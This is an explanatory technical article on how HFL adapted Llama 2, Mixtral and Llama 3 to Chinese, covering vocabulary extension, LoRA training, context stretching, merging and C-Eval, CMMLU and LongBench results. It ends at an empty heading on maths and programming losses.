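# HFL's Chinese versions of Llama 2, Mixtral and Llama 3

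## The laboratory, its releases and the method they share

Chinese-LLaMA-Alpaca-2, Chinese-Mixtral and Llama-3-Chinese are families of open large language models for Chinese. The Joint Laboratory of HIT and iFLYTEK Research (HFL) released them between July 2023 and May 2024. HFL started from models that worked mainly in English, published by the American company Meta and the French company Mistral AI, and trained them further on Chinese.

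A language model of this kind processes text as tokens, which may be words, single characters or fragments of either, and predicts each token from the ones before it. Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. "7B" in a model's name means it has about seven billion parameters.

### HFL and its first Chinese models

HFL dates from 2014. iFLYTEK's research arm and HIT-SCIR, a group at Harbin Institute of Technology (HIT), founded it under a company programme named "iFLYTEK Super Brain", according to HIT's *Gorgeous! HFL Won Complete Victory in the 5th Chinese Grammatical Error Diagnosis* (2018). iFLYTEK is a Chinese company known for speech recognition. MIT CSAIL's *CSAIL launches five-year research partnership with iFlyTek* notes that customers use the technology for translation and for transcribing court testimony.

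The laboratory's early work was on reading comprehension, grammar correction and automatic essay scoring. HIT reports that the scoring software had helped human markers in national examinations with millions of candidates. HFL also published Chinese versions of BERT, an earlier type of model for analysing text, so it had some practice in adapting Western designs to Chinese. Its profile on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models, now lists large language models first among its research topics.

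HFL released its first models of this kind on 28 March 2023. It built them from LLaMA, which Meta had released a month earlier and which understood some Chinese but wrote it poorly. *Efficient and Effective Text Encoding for Chinese LLaMA and Alpaca* (Cui, Yang and Yao, 2023) describes how HFL added 20,000 Chinese tokens to LLaMA's vocabulary (the fixed list of tokens a model can use), trained the model further on Chinese text, and then tuned it on two to four million requests and answers. The paper reports clear gains over the original in understanding and writing Chinese, at sizes of 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters.

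### Releases from July 2023 to May 2024

| Date | Release | Size | Western model underneath |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Chinese-LLaMA-2, Chinese-Alpaca-2 | 7B | Llama 2 |
| 14 August 2023 | Chinese-LLaMA-2, Chinese-Alpaca-2 | 13B | Llama 2 |
| August and September 2023 | 16K versions | 7B, 13B | Llama 2 |
| December 2023 | 64K versions | 7B | Llama 2 |
| December 2023 | Chinese-Alpaca-2-RLHF | 1.3B, 7B | Llama 2 |
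| Early 2024 | Chinese-Mixtral, Chinese-Mixtral-Instruct | 8x7B | Mixtral-8x7B-v0.1 |
| 30 April 2024 | Llama-3-Chinese-8B, Llama-3-Chinese-8B-Instruct (v1) | 8B | Llama 3 |
| 8 May 2024 | Llama-3-Chinese-8B-Instruct-v2 | 8B | Llama 3 |
| 30 May 2024 | Llama-3-Chinese-8B-Instruct-v3 | 8B | Llama 3 |

"16K" and "64K" are context lengths, meaning how many thousand tokens a model can take in at once. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is a further round of training that rewards the kind of answer people prefer. People were already voting on Chinese-Mixtral-Instruct on HFL's public comparison site by 27 February 2024, and *Rethinking LLM Language Adaptation* (Cui and Yao, 2024) described both Mixtral models in March.

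HFL announced its Llama 2 project on 19 July 2023, a day after Meta released Llama 2, and published Llama-3-Chinese-8B twelve days after Llama 3 appeared.

In the names of the Llama 2 family, "LLaMA" marks a base model, which is trained only to continue text. "Alpaca" marks an instruction model, which is trained further on example requests and answers so that it can chat. The name comes from Stanford Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that Stanford researchers tuned on 52,000 such examples in 2023. The Mixtral and Llama 3 families use "Instruct" instead of "Alpaca". On the model card for *Llama-3-Chinese-8B*, HFL warns that this base model is not suitable for conversation or question answering.

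Other groups released models with very similar names. HIT-SCIR's *Chinese-Mixtral-8x7B* is a separate model from HFL's Chinese-Mixtral, although HIT-SCIR is one of HFL's two founders. Llama中文社区, a community of Llama users, developed *Llama3-Chinese-8B-Instruct* with the company AtomEcho and published it under the account name FlagAlpha. That model has no connection with HFL's Llama-3-Chinese-8B-Instruct.

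### From base model to instruction model

HFL uses the same basic method for all three families. It starts from an open base model, continues its pre-training on Chinese text, and then tunes the result on instructions.

HFL starts from the base model even where the model's maker also offers a chat version. HFL's *FAQ* (2023) for the Llama 2 project states that Chinese-Alpaca-2 is not derived from Llama-2-Chat, Meta's instruction model.

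Continued pre-training repeats the exercise by which the base model first learned. The model receives raw text, now in Chinese, and predicts each token from those before it. Cui and colleagues write the quantity that training pushes down as

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_0, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A token that the model predicted with certainty adds nothing to the sum. One to which it gave a chance of 1 in 100 adds about 4.6. For the first Chinese LLaMA, HFL joined its documents end to end, cut them into blocks of 512 tokens and went through them once. Chinese-Mixtral also had a single pass, with 1,024 tokens at a time.

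The result is still a base model, and Cui and colleagues observe that such models hardly follow instructions, because continuing a text is a different task from doing what a user asks. HFL addresses this with instruction tuning. It puts each example request into a fixed template, places the answer directly after it, and trains the model to produce the answer token by token. The formula is the same except that it sums over only the answer's tokens, so the request affects the prediction but the model isn't trained to write requests. HFL made three passes through the instruction data when training Chinese-Mixtral-Instruct.

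The model still uses the template after training. Chinese-Alpaca-2 has a different template from the first Chinese Alpaca, and the *FAQ* lists this among the changes that older software had to accommodate.

HFL published the models from both stages so that other developers could tune a Chinese base model on their own data. The model cards for HFL's *Chinese-Mixtral-Instruct* and the first version of its *Llama-3-Chinese-8B-Instruct* each list an HFL Chinese base model as the parent.

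### LoRA and the parts that HFL trained in full

Most of a language model's parameters sit in large matrices. Ordinary training adjusts every entry of every matrix, which Cui and colleagues call prohibitively expensive for most companies and laboratories. HFL used low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead, in continued pre-training as well as in instruction tuning. LoRA leaves the original matrix $W_0$ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

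$$h = W_0x + BAx$$

Here $x$ is the input vector and $h$ is the output vector. If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The rank $r$ is small. The product $BA$ has the same shape as $W_0$, so it can change any entry, but it cannot change them all independently.

A 4096 by 4096 matrix, which fits Mixtral's internal width, holds 16,777,216 numbers. At a rank of 64, which HFL used for Mixtral, $B$ and $A$ hold 262,144 each, or 524,288 together, about 3% of the full count. Adjusting fewer numbers also saves memory outside the matrices, because AdamW, the training algorithm HFL used, keeps two running averages for every number it adjusts and none for the fixed ones.

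After training, a developer can permanently add $BA$ to $W_0$, which gives a model of the original size and speed. The developer can also distribute the thin matrices separately, as a patch for people who already have the Western model. HFL offered both patches and complete models, but for the first Chinese LLaMA it could offer only patches, because Meta's licence prohibited distributing the full weights.

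For Chinese-Mixtral, HFL used QLoRA, a variant that stores the fixed weights in compressed form to save more memory. It trained the model on 48 Nvidia A40 processors, each with 48 GB of memory. HFL had used up to 48 A40s for the first Chinese LLaMA, a far smaller model.

HFL trained the input embeddings and the output layer in full, without LoRA. The input embeddings are a table that turns each token into a vector, and the output layer turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. With Mixtral's 32,000 tokens and a vector width of 4,096, each holds about 131 million numbers.

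Most of the parameters HFL trained in the first Chinese LLaMA-7B were in the embeddings and output layer. HFL trained the model in two stages: first the embeddings alone, then the embeddings, the output layer and LoRA matrices of rank 8 in the attention parts of the network. It dropped this arrangement for later models because it was less efficient. Cui and colleagues put the trainable share of the model at 2.97% in the first stage and 6.06% in the second. The output layer is as big as the embedding table, so the two together account for about 5.9 of the 6.06 percentage points, leaving only about 0.1 for LoRA. LoRA's share grew later, when HFL raised the rank and applied LoRA to more matrices, but HFL never relied on LoRA alone.

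The *FAQ* gives cost and efficiency as the reasons for not training the whole model. HFL believed that Llama 2 already understood some Chinese and that LoRA could build on this quickly. It said it could not yet conclude whether full training would have produced a better model, and acknowledged that performance was not the only consideration. HFL explains this budget decision fairly, but the decision limits what we can learn from its test results, which measure continued pre-training with LoRA on a modest set of processors. A disappointing score may reflect too little training rather than a fault in the idea of adapting a Western model, and Cui and colleagues list insufficient training as a limitation of the first models. They also planned to look for alternatives to LoRA, but Chinese-Mixtral used a form of it again a year later.

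### Mixture of experts

Mixtral's design differs from that of the Llama models. All these models are stacks of layers. Each layer normally has an attention part, which gives each token information from the tokens before it, and one feedforward network, which then processes each token separately. Each of Mixtral's 32 layers has eight feedforward networks, called "experts", instead of one. This design is called a mixture of experts.

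A small router chooses two of the eight experts for each token. In Cui and Yao's description, the router multiplies the token's vector by a matrix with eight columns to get one score per expert, then converts the scores into probabilities. It keeps the two highest and rescales them to add up to one. If the two probabilities are 0.5 and 0.3, the weights become 0.625 and 0.375, and the layer adds the two experts' outputs in that proportion. The next token may go to a different pair. Each token uses only about 13 billion parameters, but the computer has to hold all eight experts in memory.

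Training can go wrong if the router sends nearly all tokens to a few experts. Mixtral's training therefore includes a penalty for uneven routing, which HFL kept at the default weight of 0.02. The penalty is $8\sum_i f_i P_i$, where $f_i$ is the fraction of tokens for which expert $i$ is the top choice and $P_i$ is the average probability that the router gives it. It equals 1 when routing is perfectly even and 8 when the router sends every token to the same expert with probability 1.

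To find out which experts matter, Cui and Yao also switched off one expert at a time in Chinese-Mixtral and measured the effect on an exam test and on the prediction of ordinary text. Losing an expert in the lower layers did the most damage. In the upper layers, switching off certain experts even raised the exam score. The most important expert was in one of the lowest layers but did not handle the most tokens in that layer, so token count is a poor guide to an expert's importance.

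### C-Eval and CMMLU

HFL evaluated its models mainly on two multiple-choice tests in Chinese. C-Eval covers 52 subjects in the sciences, social sciences, humanities and other fields. It has 1,346 validation questions and 12,342 test questions, each with four options. Developers submit their model's answers to the official leaderboard to get a score on the test questions. CMMLU has about 11,500 questions on 67 topics, from basic school subjects to advanced professional ones.

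Random guessing among four options scores 25% on average, so that is the baseline. Meta's original LLaMA-7B scored 25.6 on the C-Eval validation questions without worked examples, which is hardly distinguishable from chance. Scores are also less precise on the validation set because it has fewer questions than the test set. For a model that gets about half of them right, the 95% margin of error from sampling alone is roughly 2.7 points either way on the validation questions and 0.9 on the test questions. A one-point gap between two models on the validation set is therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

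HFL took its models' answers from their next-token probabilities instead of having them write the answers out. Cui and colleagues added up the probabilities of the tokens that stood for each letter and chose the letter with the highest total. They ran the test zero-shot, with no worked examples in the prompt, and 5-shot, with five. On the validation questions, the five examples raised the score of the first Chinese-LLaMA-13B, a base model, from 29.4 to 35.0, but lowered that of Chinese-Alpaca-13B, an instruction model, from 37.1 to 36.3. This is probably because the examples show a base model what form the answer should take, which an instruction model has already learned.

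Scores also depend on who runs the test. C-Eval's organisers measured the first Chinese-Alpaca-13B at 30.9, while HFL got 36.7 from the same model with its own prompt template and way of reading the answer. That 5.8-point difference is larger than many gaps between rival models, so comparisons are safest among scores that HFL produced with one script. Neither test shows how well a model writes Chinese, because the model only has to pick a letter.

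## Vocabulary and context length

The amount of Chinese text a model can process at once depends on its context length and its tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. For the Llama 2 family, HFL added Chinese tokens so that each token covered more text, and also released versions with longer contexts. It kept the original vocabularies of Mixtral and Llama 3.

### How Llama 2 reads Chinese

Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and Cui and Yao counted only about 700 Chinese ones among them. Ordinary Chinese text uses several thousand characters. The tokenizer splits any character missing from its vocabulary into bytes, usually three for a Chinese character.

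Llama 2 uses the same tokenizer as the first LLaMA, which has a token for 学 but none for 哲. The tokenizer therefore splits 哲学 ("philosophy") into four tokens: the bytes E5, 93 and B2 for 哲, followed by 学. HFL's first Chinese LLaMA has a single token for the whole word.

Cui and colleagues give an example sentence of 28 characters, which takes 35 tokens with the original vocabulary and 16 with HFL's. The original vocabulary splits only three of the characters into bytes, and giving each of those its own token would save six tokens. The other 13 tokens are saved by using tokens that cover several characters, such as 人工智能 ("artificial intelligence"). Cui and colleagues add that the same byte tokens also serve other languages, which makes it hard for a model to learn what they mean in Chinese.

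To extend the vocabulary, HFL trained a separate tokenizer on Chinese text and merged its tokens with the original ones, dropping duplicates. This gave the first Chinese LLaMA a vocabulary of 49,953 tokens and Chinese-LLaMA-2 one of 55,296. Each new token needs a row in the input embeddings and another in the output layer. HFL appended these rows to the end, so the existing tokens kept their vectors. With vectors of 4,096 numbers, as in Llama-2-7B, the 23,296 extra tokens in Chinese-LLaMA-2 add about 191 million parameters.

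Cui and Yao measured the savings on the Chinese Wikipedia of November 2023:

| Tokenizer | Vocabulary | Chinese tokens | Tokens for Chinese Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 32,000 | 700 | 1,432 million |
| Chinese-LLaMA-2 | 55,296 | 23,933 | 803 million |
| Mixtral | 32,000 | 1,459 | 1,180 million |
| Mixtral with added Chinese tokens | 55,296 | 24,644 | 795 million |

Llama 2's token count for Chinese text fell by 43.9%, so the same context length holds about 1.8 times as much of it. The model also writes Chinese faster, because it produces one token at a time. The potential reduction was smaller for Mixtral, because its original vocabulary already encoded the text in about 18% fewer tokens than Llama 2's.

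### Chinese-Mixtral with and without new tokens

A shorter encoding does not necessarily make a model more accurate. Cui and Yao tested this by training Chinese-Mixtral and Chinese-Mixtral-Instruct a second time with the extended vocabulary and an otherwise identical recipe. Each new token started with the average of the vectors of the pieces into which the old tokenizer would have split it:

$$e_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} e_{s_j}$$

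where $s_1, \ldots, s_m$ are the pieces. For a word of two characters that each had a token already, the new vector starts halfway between theirs. Cui and Yao found that this worked better than starting from random numbers.

The models with new tokens scored lower on all three 5-shot tests. MMLU is an English multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

| Test | Base model, original vocabulary | Base model, new tokens | Instruction model, original vocabulary | Instruction model, new tokens |
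|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-Eval | 54.2 | 48.9 | 55.0 | 52.5 |
| CMMLU | 51.0 | 46.5 | 53.0 | 51.7 |
| MMLU | 67.1 | 65.8 | 69.6 | 68.6 |

The choice of questions can't explain losses as large as the base model's, which are 5.3 points on C-Eval and 4.5 on CMMLU. The evidence is weaker for the instruction model. Its C-Eval scores come from the small validation set, where a gap of 2.5 points could be chance, and its CMMLU gap of 1.3 points is borderline. Still, all six differences are in the same direction.

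Cui and Yao conclude that vocabulary extension "might not be a necessity" when adapting an English-based model. That is reasonable for the amount of training they did, but the experiment doesn't show whether new tokens are a bad idea in general or whether these ones had too little training. HFL used only 20GB of text, about 7 billion tokens with Mixtral's own vocabulary. If the extended vocabulary shortened that text by about as much as it shortened Wikipedia, the extended model was trained on only about 4.7 billion tokens. At HFL's batch size of 1,152 passages of 1,024 tokens, the extended model had roughly 4,000 training steps instead of 5,900, even though it had more to learn.

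The instruction models offer some support for this explanation. After tuning on five million examples, the C-Eval gap shrank from 5.3 points to 2.5 and the CMMLU gap from 4.5 to 1.3, as expected if the new embeddings were still improving. But instruction tuning may also narrow differences between models for other reasons, such as teaching both the answer format.

### Evidence from other models

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) also found in *LLaMA Beyond English* that new tokens did harm, but with even less training. They trained two versions of the first LLaMA on the same 0.5 billion tokens of Chinese, one with an extended vocabulary, and then tuned both on 950,000 instructions. GPT-4 graded the answers to 453 tasks from 0 to 3 on accuracy, fluency and three other qualities. The version with the original vocabulary averaged 2.399 and the extended one 2.279. A LLaMA with no further Chinese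 pre-training scored 2.379 after the same instruction tuning, so adding tokens and pre-training on the Chinese text gave a worse result than doing neither.

Zhao and colleagues go further and advise against adding tokens to the vocabulary for any training run in the tens of billions of tokens. They compared their own model, trained on 0.5 billion tokens without an extended vocabulary, with HFL's first Chinese LLaMA, which had an extended vocabulary and 30 billion tokens of Chinese training. They report that their model did better at every scale of instruction tuning. This is true for 1,000 instructions (1.562 against 1.244) and 5,000 (1.623 against 1.432), but with 950,000, HFL's model was very slightly ahead (2.406 against 2.399). The two models also differed in their training text, so this comparison is much weaker evidence than the one with equal data.

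Research from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports the view that new tokens need a lot of training. *PLLuM* (2025), which describes a family of Polish models, reports an attempt to enlarge Llama 3.1's vocabulary from 128,000 tokens to 154,000. Polish text then took fewer tokens, but the extended models did worse than models with the original vocabulary. The extended models were at a disadvantage, because they were trained on 1 billion and 10 billion tokens, while the others were trained on the full Polish corpus.

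In *Merge-Based Vocabulary Extension Stalls at the Pre-Tokenizer*, Chaudhary (2026) trained two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B, with and without 32,000 new tokens, on the same 1GB of Nepali and 1GB of English. He measured bits per byte, which divides the prediction loss by the length of the text in bytes so that longer tokens alone don't improve the score. The original vocabulary gave the best Nepali result under every recipe he tried.

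Chaudhary also compared two ways of extending the vocabulary. One compressed the text more, so it took 26% fewer training steps. When both methods were trained on the same amount of text, the one that compressed more did worse on both Qwen and Llama. When both were trained for the same number of steps, it did better on Qwen but still worse on Llama. Fewer training steps may therefore explain part of the loss in HFL's experiment, but probably not all of it.

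The penalty seems to disappear with more training text. *Beyond Initialization Loss* (2026) reports a run of about 50 billion tokens, half Hindi and half English, which is about seven times as much text as Chinese-Mixtral received. The extended model scored about the same as the unextended reference model on a Hindi knowledge test (63.77 against 63.56) and 0.41 points lower in English. Its encoding was also shorter.

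The closest recent test for Chinese gave mixed results. In *Parameter-Efficient Vocabulary Expansion via Cross-Lingual Embedding Alignment*, Soegeng, Qorib and colleagues (2026) trained the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo 3 on translated sentence pairs in ten languages at once, including nearly 12 million in Chinese. They initialised new tokens by averaging, as HFL did. In Chinese, the extended model did worse on Belebele, a reading comprehension test (51.56 against 54.78), but far better at finding exact answers in the XQuAD test (32.18 against 21.60). It gained less than one point on a Chinese version of MMLU.

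Soegeng and colleagues suggest that new tokens often perform poorly because they have had far fewer training steps than the old ones. Starting each new word with the vector of its English translation instead of random numbers raised their average XQuAD score from 29.68 to 44.39. HFL started each new token with the average of its old pieces' vectors, which carries less information than a translation's vector, particularly for a character made of bytes. Better starting vectors might have reduced HFL's losses, but no one has tested this on Chinese-Mixtral.

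HFL kept Llama 3's original vocabulary. Meta had already enlarged it to 128,256 tokens, and HFL found that it encoded Chinese with about 95% of Chinese-LLaMA-2's efficiency. Adding tokens could have shortened encoded Chinese text by only about 5%, and the Mixtral experiment had shown that doing so might reduce accuracy.

### Stretching the context

Llama 2 can take in 4,096 tokens. Its limit comes from the way the model represents the order of words. Inside each attention part, the model treats a token's vector as pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle that grows with the token's position $m$:

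$$\text{angle}_i = m\,\theta_i, \qquad \theta_i = 10000^{-2i/d}$$

Here $i$ numbers the pairs from zero, and $d$ is the length of the vector, which is 128 in Llama 2. The first pair turns by one radian (57 degrees) per token. The last pair turns by only 27 degrees over the whole 4,096 tokens. At position 12,000 it would reach 79 degrees, an angle that did not occur in training, and the model's predictions there become unreliable.

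HFL's 16K models use position interpolation, which squeezes the longer range of positions into the old one. If $L$ is the old context length and $L'$ the new one, each position becomes

$$m' = m\,\frac{L}{L'}$$

Stretching the context from 4K to 16K divides every position by four, so position 12,000 is treated as 3,000 and the slowest pair turns by 20 degrees, an angle already covered in training. But neighbouring tokens now differ by only a quarter of a position, which makes them harder to tell apart, so the model needs some further training to adapt.

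NTK scaling avoids squeezing all the pairs equally. It takes its name from the neural tangent kernel, a piece of theory about how networks learn. The method replaces the 10,000 in the formula with a larger number:

$$b' = 10000 \cdot s^{\,d/(d-2)}$$

where $s$ is the stretching factor. For a factor of four, $b'$ is about 40,900. The slowest pair then turns four times more slowly, just as in position interpolation, while the fastest keeps its original speed and still separates neighbouring tokens. This works without further training. HFL's *FAQ* suggests it as a way to take the 16K models to between 24K and 32K.

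For the 64K models HFL used YaRN, which treats fast and slow pairs differently:

$$\theta_i' = (1-\gamma_i)\,\frac{\theta_i}{s} + \gamma_i\,\theta_i$$

The weight $\gamma_i$ depends on how many full turns a pair makes within the original context. With the usual settings for Llama models, the weight is 0 for pairs that make less than one turn, and YaRN slows these down by the full factor. The weight is 1 for pairs that make more than 32 turns, which YaRN leaves unchanged. For pairs in between, YaRN mixes the two treatments. YaRN also multiplies the attention scores by $(0.1\ln s + 1)^2$, which is about 1.63 for a stretch from 4K to 64K. This keeps the model's attention from spreading too thinly over the extra tokens. HFL tuned *Chinese-Alpaca-2-7B-64K* from the standard Chinese-Alpaca-2-7B, according to its model card.

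HFL originally considered 16K to 32K enough for everyday use, citing the context lengths OpenAI offered at the time. The *FAQ* also advises users to use the standard model for texts within 4K and the 16K version mainly for 8K to 16K.

### What longer contexts gained

HFL tested these models on the Chinese and programming tasks of LongBench, a set of tests on long documents. Most of its tasks average between 5,000 and 15,000 words. Cui and colleagues report these averages:

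| Model | Standard (4K) | 16K | 64K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B | 11.0 | 15.8 | 16.0 |
| Chinese-LLaMA-2-13B | 13.2 | 17.3 | – |
| Chinese-Alpaca-2-7B | 23.2 | 28.6 | 29.3 |
| Chinese-Alpaca-2-13B | 23.7 | 29.7 | – |

Extending the context from 4K to 16K raised Chinese-Alpaca-2-7B's score by 5.4 points, but extending it to 64K added only 0.7 more. Many of the documents probably fitted into 16K already, so a longer context would not have given the model more of their text. Some task scores changed more, with the 64K version doing better than the 16K version at answering questions about several documents (28.1 against 23.3) and learning from examples in the prompt (39.0 against 29.0), but worse at completing code (44.6 against 49.6). HFL changed the method of extending the context along with the length, so these scores do not isolate the effect of either.

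Mixtral already had a 32K context, so HFL did not need to extend it. However, HFL trained Chinese-Mixtral on passages of just 1,024 tokens, which might have damaged its handling of longer ones. Cui and Yao checked this with perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. They could compare the original and Chinese models directly because the models shared a vocabulary. Perplexity was lowest at 48K, beyond the official limit, and Cui and Yao still considered the results decent at 128K.

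Perplexity is a limited test of long-text ability, however, as Cui and Yao acknowledge. It averages over all tokens, and a model can predict most of them from the last few sentences. A model that never used the opening of a long document could still get a good score. LongBench asks for information from the document, and there Chinese-Mixtral did badly:

| Model | Several documents | Summaries | Code | Synthetic tasks | Average of all six categories |
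|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B-v0.1 | 9.5 | 16.4 | 57.2 | 83.5 | 41.4 |
| Chinese-Mixtral | 23.7 | 0.4 | 27.4 | 14.0 | 23.3 |
| Chinese-Mixtral-Instruct | 34.2 | 16.4 | 56.1 | 89.5 | 48.1 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 35.7 | 15.4 | 63.6 | 98.0 | 52.5 |

Chinese pre-training cut Mixtral's average from 41.4 to 23.3. HFL saw a similar fall with Llama 3, from 31.6 to 14.6.

The Mixtral model seems to have lost more of its tendency to follow prompts than of its ability to use long text. Instruction tuning raised its score on the synthetic tasks from 14.0 to 89.5, although HFL again trained with a context of only 1,024 tokens. Such short examples could hardly have taught the model to search long documents from scratch. The model still fell short of Mistral AI's own instruction model, which averaged 52.5. Cui and Yao note that Mistral AI's model, unlike theirs, was also trained on human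 preferences.

The lack of English in the training text may have contributed to the falls. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation* (2025) reports that mixing in English did little for a model's perplexity in the new language but considerably improved its scores on practical tasks, by more than seven points for Llama 2 13B in Basque. HFL continued Mixtral's pre-training on a Chinese corpus, so the same effect could explain why Chinese-Mixtral predicted long texts well but failed at tasks that used them. HFL did not test this by training a version with English mixed in.

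## Training on Chinese text and instructions, and what the tests showed

HFL trained each family first on Chinese text and then on about five million instructions. Training on Chinese text raised Llama 2's exam scores but not those of Mixtral or Llama 3, which started with more knowledge. It also made all three base models much worse at maths tests that require a written answer. Instruction tuning reversed most of that decline in the two families for which HFL published scores at every stage.

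### Training data

HFL had two collections of Chinese text, one of 20GB and one of 120GB. The smaller is a general corpus that HFL had already used for its Chinese BERT models. The larger adds encyclopedia articles and pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Zhao and colleagues estimated that the larger collection contains about 30 billion tokens.

| | Llama 2 family | Mixtral family | Llama 3 family |
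|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese text | 120GB | 20GB | 120GB |
| Approximate tokens | 30 billion | 7 billion | 30 billion |
| Instructions | 5 million | 5 million | 5 million |
| Vocabulary | extended | original | original |

HFL applied QLoRA to Mixtral's attention parts, experts and router. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, rose to 0.0001 over the first 5% of training and then fell gradually.

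For the first Chinese Alpaca's instruction data, Cui and colleagues combined translation exercises, existing Chinese task collections and the Stanford Alpaca examples with requests and answers generated by ChatGPT. According to HFL's *FAQ*, Chinese-Alpaca-2 also learned from a large amount of ChatGPT output, which is why it sometimes introduces itself as ChatGPT.

HFL had some evidence from its first models that more text of this kind would not help much on exams. Increasing the text from 20GB to 120GB changed the 7B base model's 5-shot C-Eval test score from 27.2 to 28.4 and the 13B base model's from 33.7 to 33.3. The instruction models gained more, with the 13B version rising from 36.7 to 41.5 zero-shot. Cui and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning lets a model use the extra text. However, HFL also tuned the better 13B model on 4.3 million instructions instead of 3 million, and with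 a LoRA rank of 64 instead of 8, so the extra text may not have caused the gain.

### Exam scores beside the starting models

HFL did not publish scores for the original Llama 2 alongside its own. *Baichuan 2* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2023), a report on a rival Chinese model, gives scores for both sizes of Llama 2. HFL did test the original Mixtral and Llama 3 on C-Eval. For Llama 3 on CMMLU, the table uses two scores from *Towards Effective and Efficient Continual Pre-training of Large Language Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a Renmin University paper that compares HFL's base model with Meta's. All of HFL's scores below are 5-shot, and its C-Eval scores are for the test questions.

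| HFL model | Starting model | C-Eval before | C-Eval after | CMMLU before | CMMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B | Llama 2 7B | 28.9 | 34.2 | 31.4 | 34.1 |
| Chinese-Alpaca-2-7B | Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B | 34.2 | 39.5 | 34.1 | 41.8 |
| Chinese-LLaMA-2-13B | Llama 2 13B | 35.8 | 41.6 | 38.0 | 42.5 |
| Chinese-Alpaca-2-13B | Chinese-LLaMA-2-13B | 41.6 | 44.0 | 42.5 | 45.5 |
| Chinese-Mixtral | Mixtral-8x7B-v0.1 | 50.3 | 49.1 | 51.6 | 51.0 |
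| Chinese-Mixtral-Instruct | Chinese-Mixtral | 49.1 | 51.5 | 51.0 | 53.0 |
| Llama-3-Chinese-8B | Llama 3 8B | 49.4 | 49.0 | 51.0 | 51.2 |
| Llama-3-Chinese-8B-Instruct (v1) | Llama-3-Chinese-8B | 49.0 | 49.4 | – | – |
| Llama-3-Chinese-8B-Instruct-v2 | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 51.0 | 49.8 | – | – |

The Llama 2 comparison mixes two laboratories' methods, which seem to agree fairly well. Yang and colleagues and HFL both tested the first LLaMA at 7B and 13B, and HFL's Chinese-Alpaca-Plus-13B. HFL's 5-shot C-Eval scores were 0.7 to 1.1 points higher on all three. Allowing for this difference, Chinese pre-training probably raised Llama 2's C-Eval score by four to five points.

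Training on Chinese text did not improve the stronger models. Llama 3's fall of 0.4 points on C-Eval is well within the margin of error, and Renmin University measured a rise of 0.7 in its own C-Eval test. Mixtral's fall of 1.2 points is borderline, but its score fell further without worked examples, from 46.1 to 43.1. Cui and Yao conclude that their models brought significant improvements over Mixtral on Chinese tasks. Their exam results support this only for the instruction model, which scored 1.2 points above the original Mixtral on C-Eval and 1.4 above on CMMLU.

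Mixtral received only a sixth as much text as Llama 2, but that can't fully explain why it did not improve, because Llama 3 received the full 120GB and did not improve either. A more likely reason is that the newer models already knew most of what they could learn from this text about exam subjects. Llama 2 7B scored only four points above random guessing, so it had much more to gain.

Even for Llama 2, HFL's version had better exam scores but not better answers. Zhao and colleagues instruction-tuned Llama 2 7B and Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B and had GPT-4 grade their answers, as they did when testing new tokens. The original averaged 2.448 out of 3 and HFL's version averaged 2.360. HFL's version was slightly more fluent (2.838 against 2.822) but less accurate (1.701 against 1.868).

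In HFL's results on C-Eval, Chinese-Alpaca-Plus-33B, built on the first LLaMA, matched or beat the newer Chinese-Alpaca-2-13B, built on Llama 2. The newer model reached a similar level with well under half the parameters, which mainly helps people with limited hardware.

### Starting from a base model or an instruction model

HFL had always begun with the base model. With Mixtral it tested the alternative by running the same two training stages on Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct-v0.1, Mistral AI's own instruction model. Cui and Yao report these 5-shot scores:

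| Model | C-Eval | CMMLU | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral base model | 54.6 | 51.6 | 69.0 |
| after Chinese text | 54.2 | 51.0 | 67.1 |
| after instructions | 55.0 | 53.0 | 69.6 |
| Mixtral instruction model | 54.0 | 51.6 | 70.4 |
| after Chinese text | 52.5 | 50.0 | 66.1 |
| after instructions | 52.7 | 51.7 | 67.6 |

The instruction model scored higher than the base model in English before HFL's training and two points lower after it. Training on Chinese text lowered its MMLU score by 4.3 points, and training on HFL's instructions recovered only 1.5. The 2.3-point gap on C-Eval was measured on the small validation set and could be chance, but the base model also came out ahead on the other two tests. Cui and Yao recommend starting from the base model.

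That advice applies to a recipe that includes continued pre-training, which HFL tried leaving out with Llama 3. Instruct v1 started from Meta's base model and went through continued pre-training on 120GB of Chinese text, then instruction training, while v2 started from Meta's instruction model and received only HFL's instruction training. On C-Eval, v2 scored 49.8 and v1 scored 49.4, effectively a tie, so the extra Chinese text gave v1 no measurable advantage on this exam. Both versions scored below Meta's unmodified instruction model, which scored 51.0.

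For v3, HFL merged v1, v2 and Meta's instruction model, then tuned the result on about 5,000 examples. Merging combines the weights of models that share an architecture. In its simplest form it is a weighted average,

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = w_1\theta_1 + w_2\theta_2 + w_3\theta_3, \qquad w_1 + w_2 + w_3 = 1,$$

where each $\theta$ stands for all the weights of one model. It can work when the models descend from the same original, as these do, because their weights have not moved far apart. A change that only one model acquired shrinks in the average, while a change they share remains.

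Instruct v3 scored 52.4 and was the only version to beat Meta's model. The gain of 1.4 points reflects the merge and the 5,000 examples together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. *Soro* (2026) describes a later model for Tajik whose developers used merging for a similar purpose. They trained Google's Gemma 3 with LoRA on Tajik text, tuned it on conversations and averaged the result with the original model to recover general abilities lost during training.

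### Losses in maths and programming

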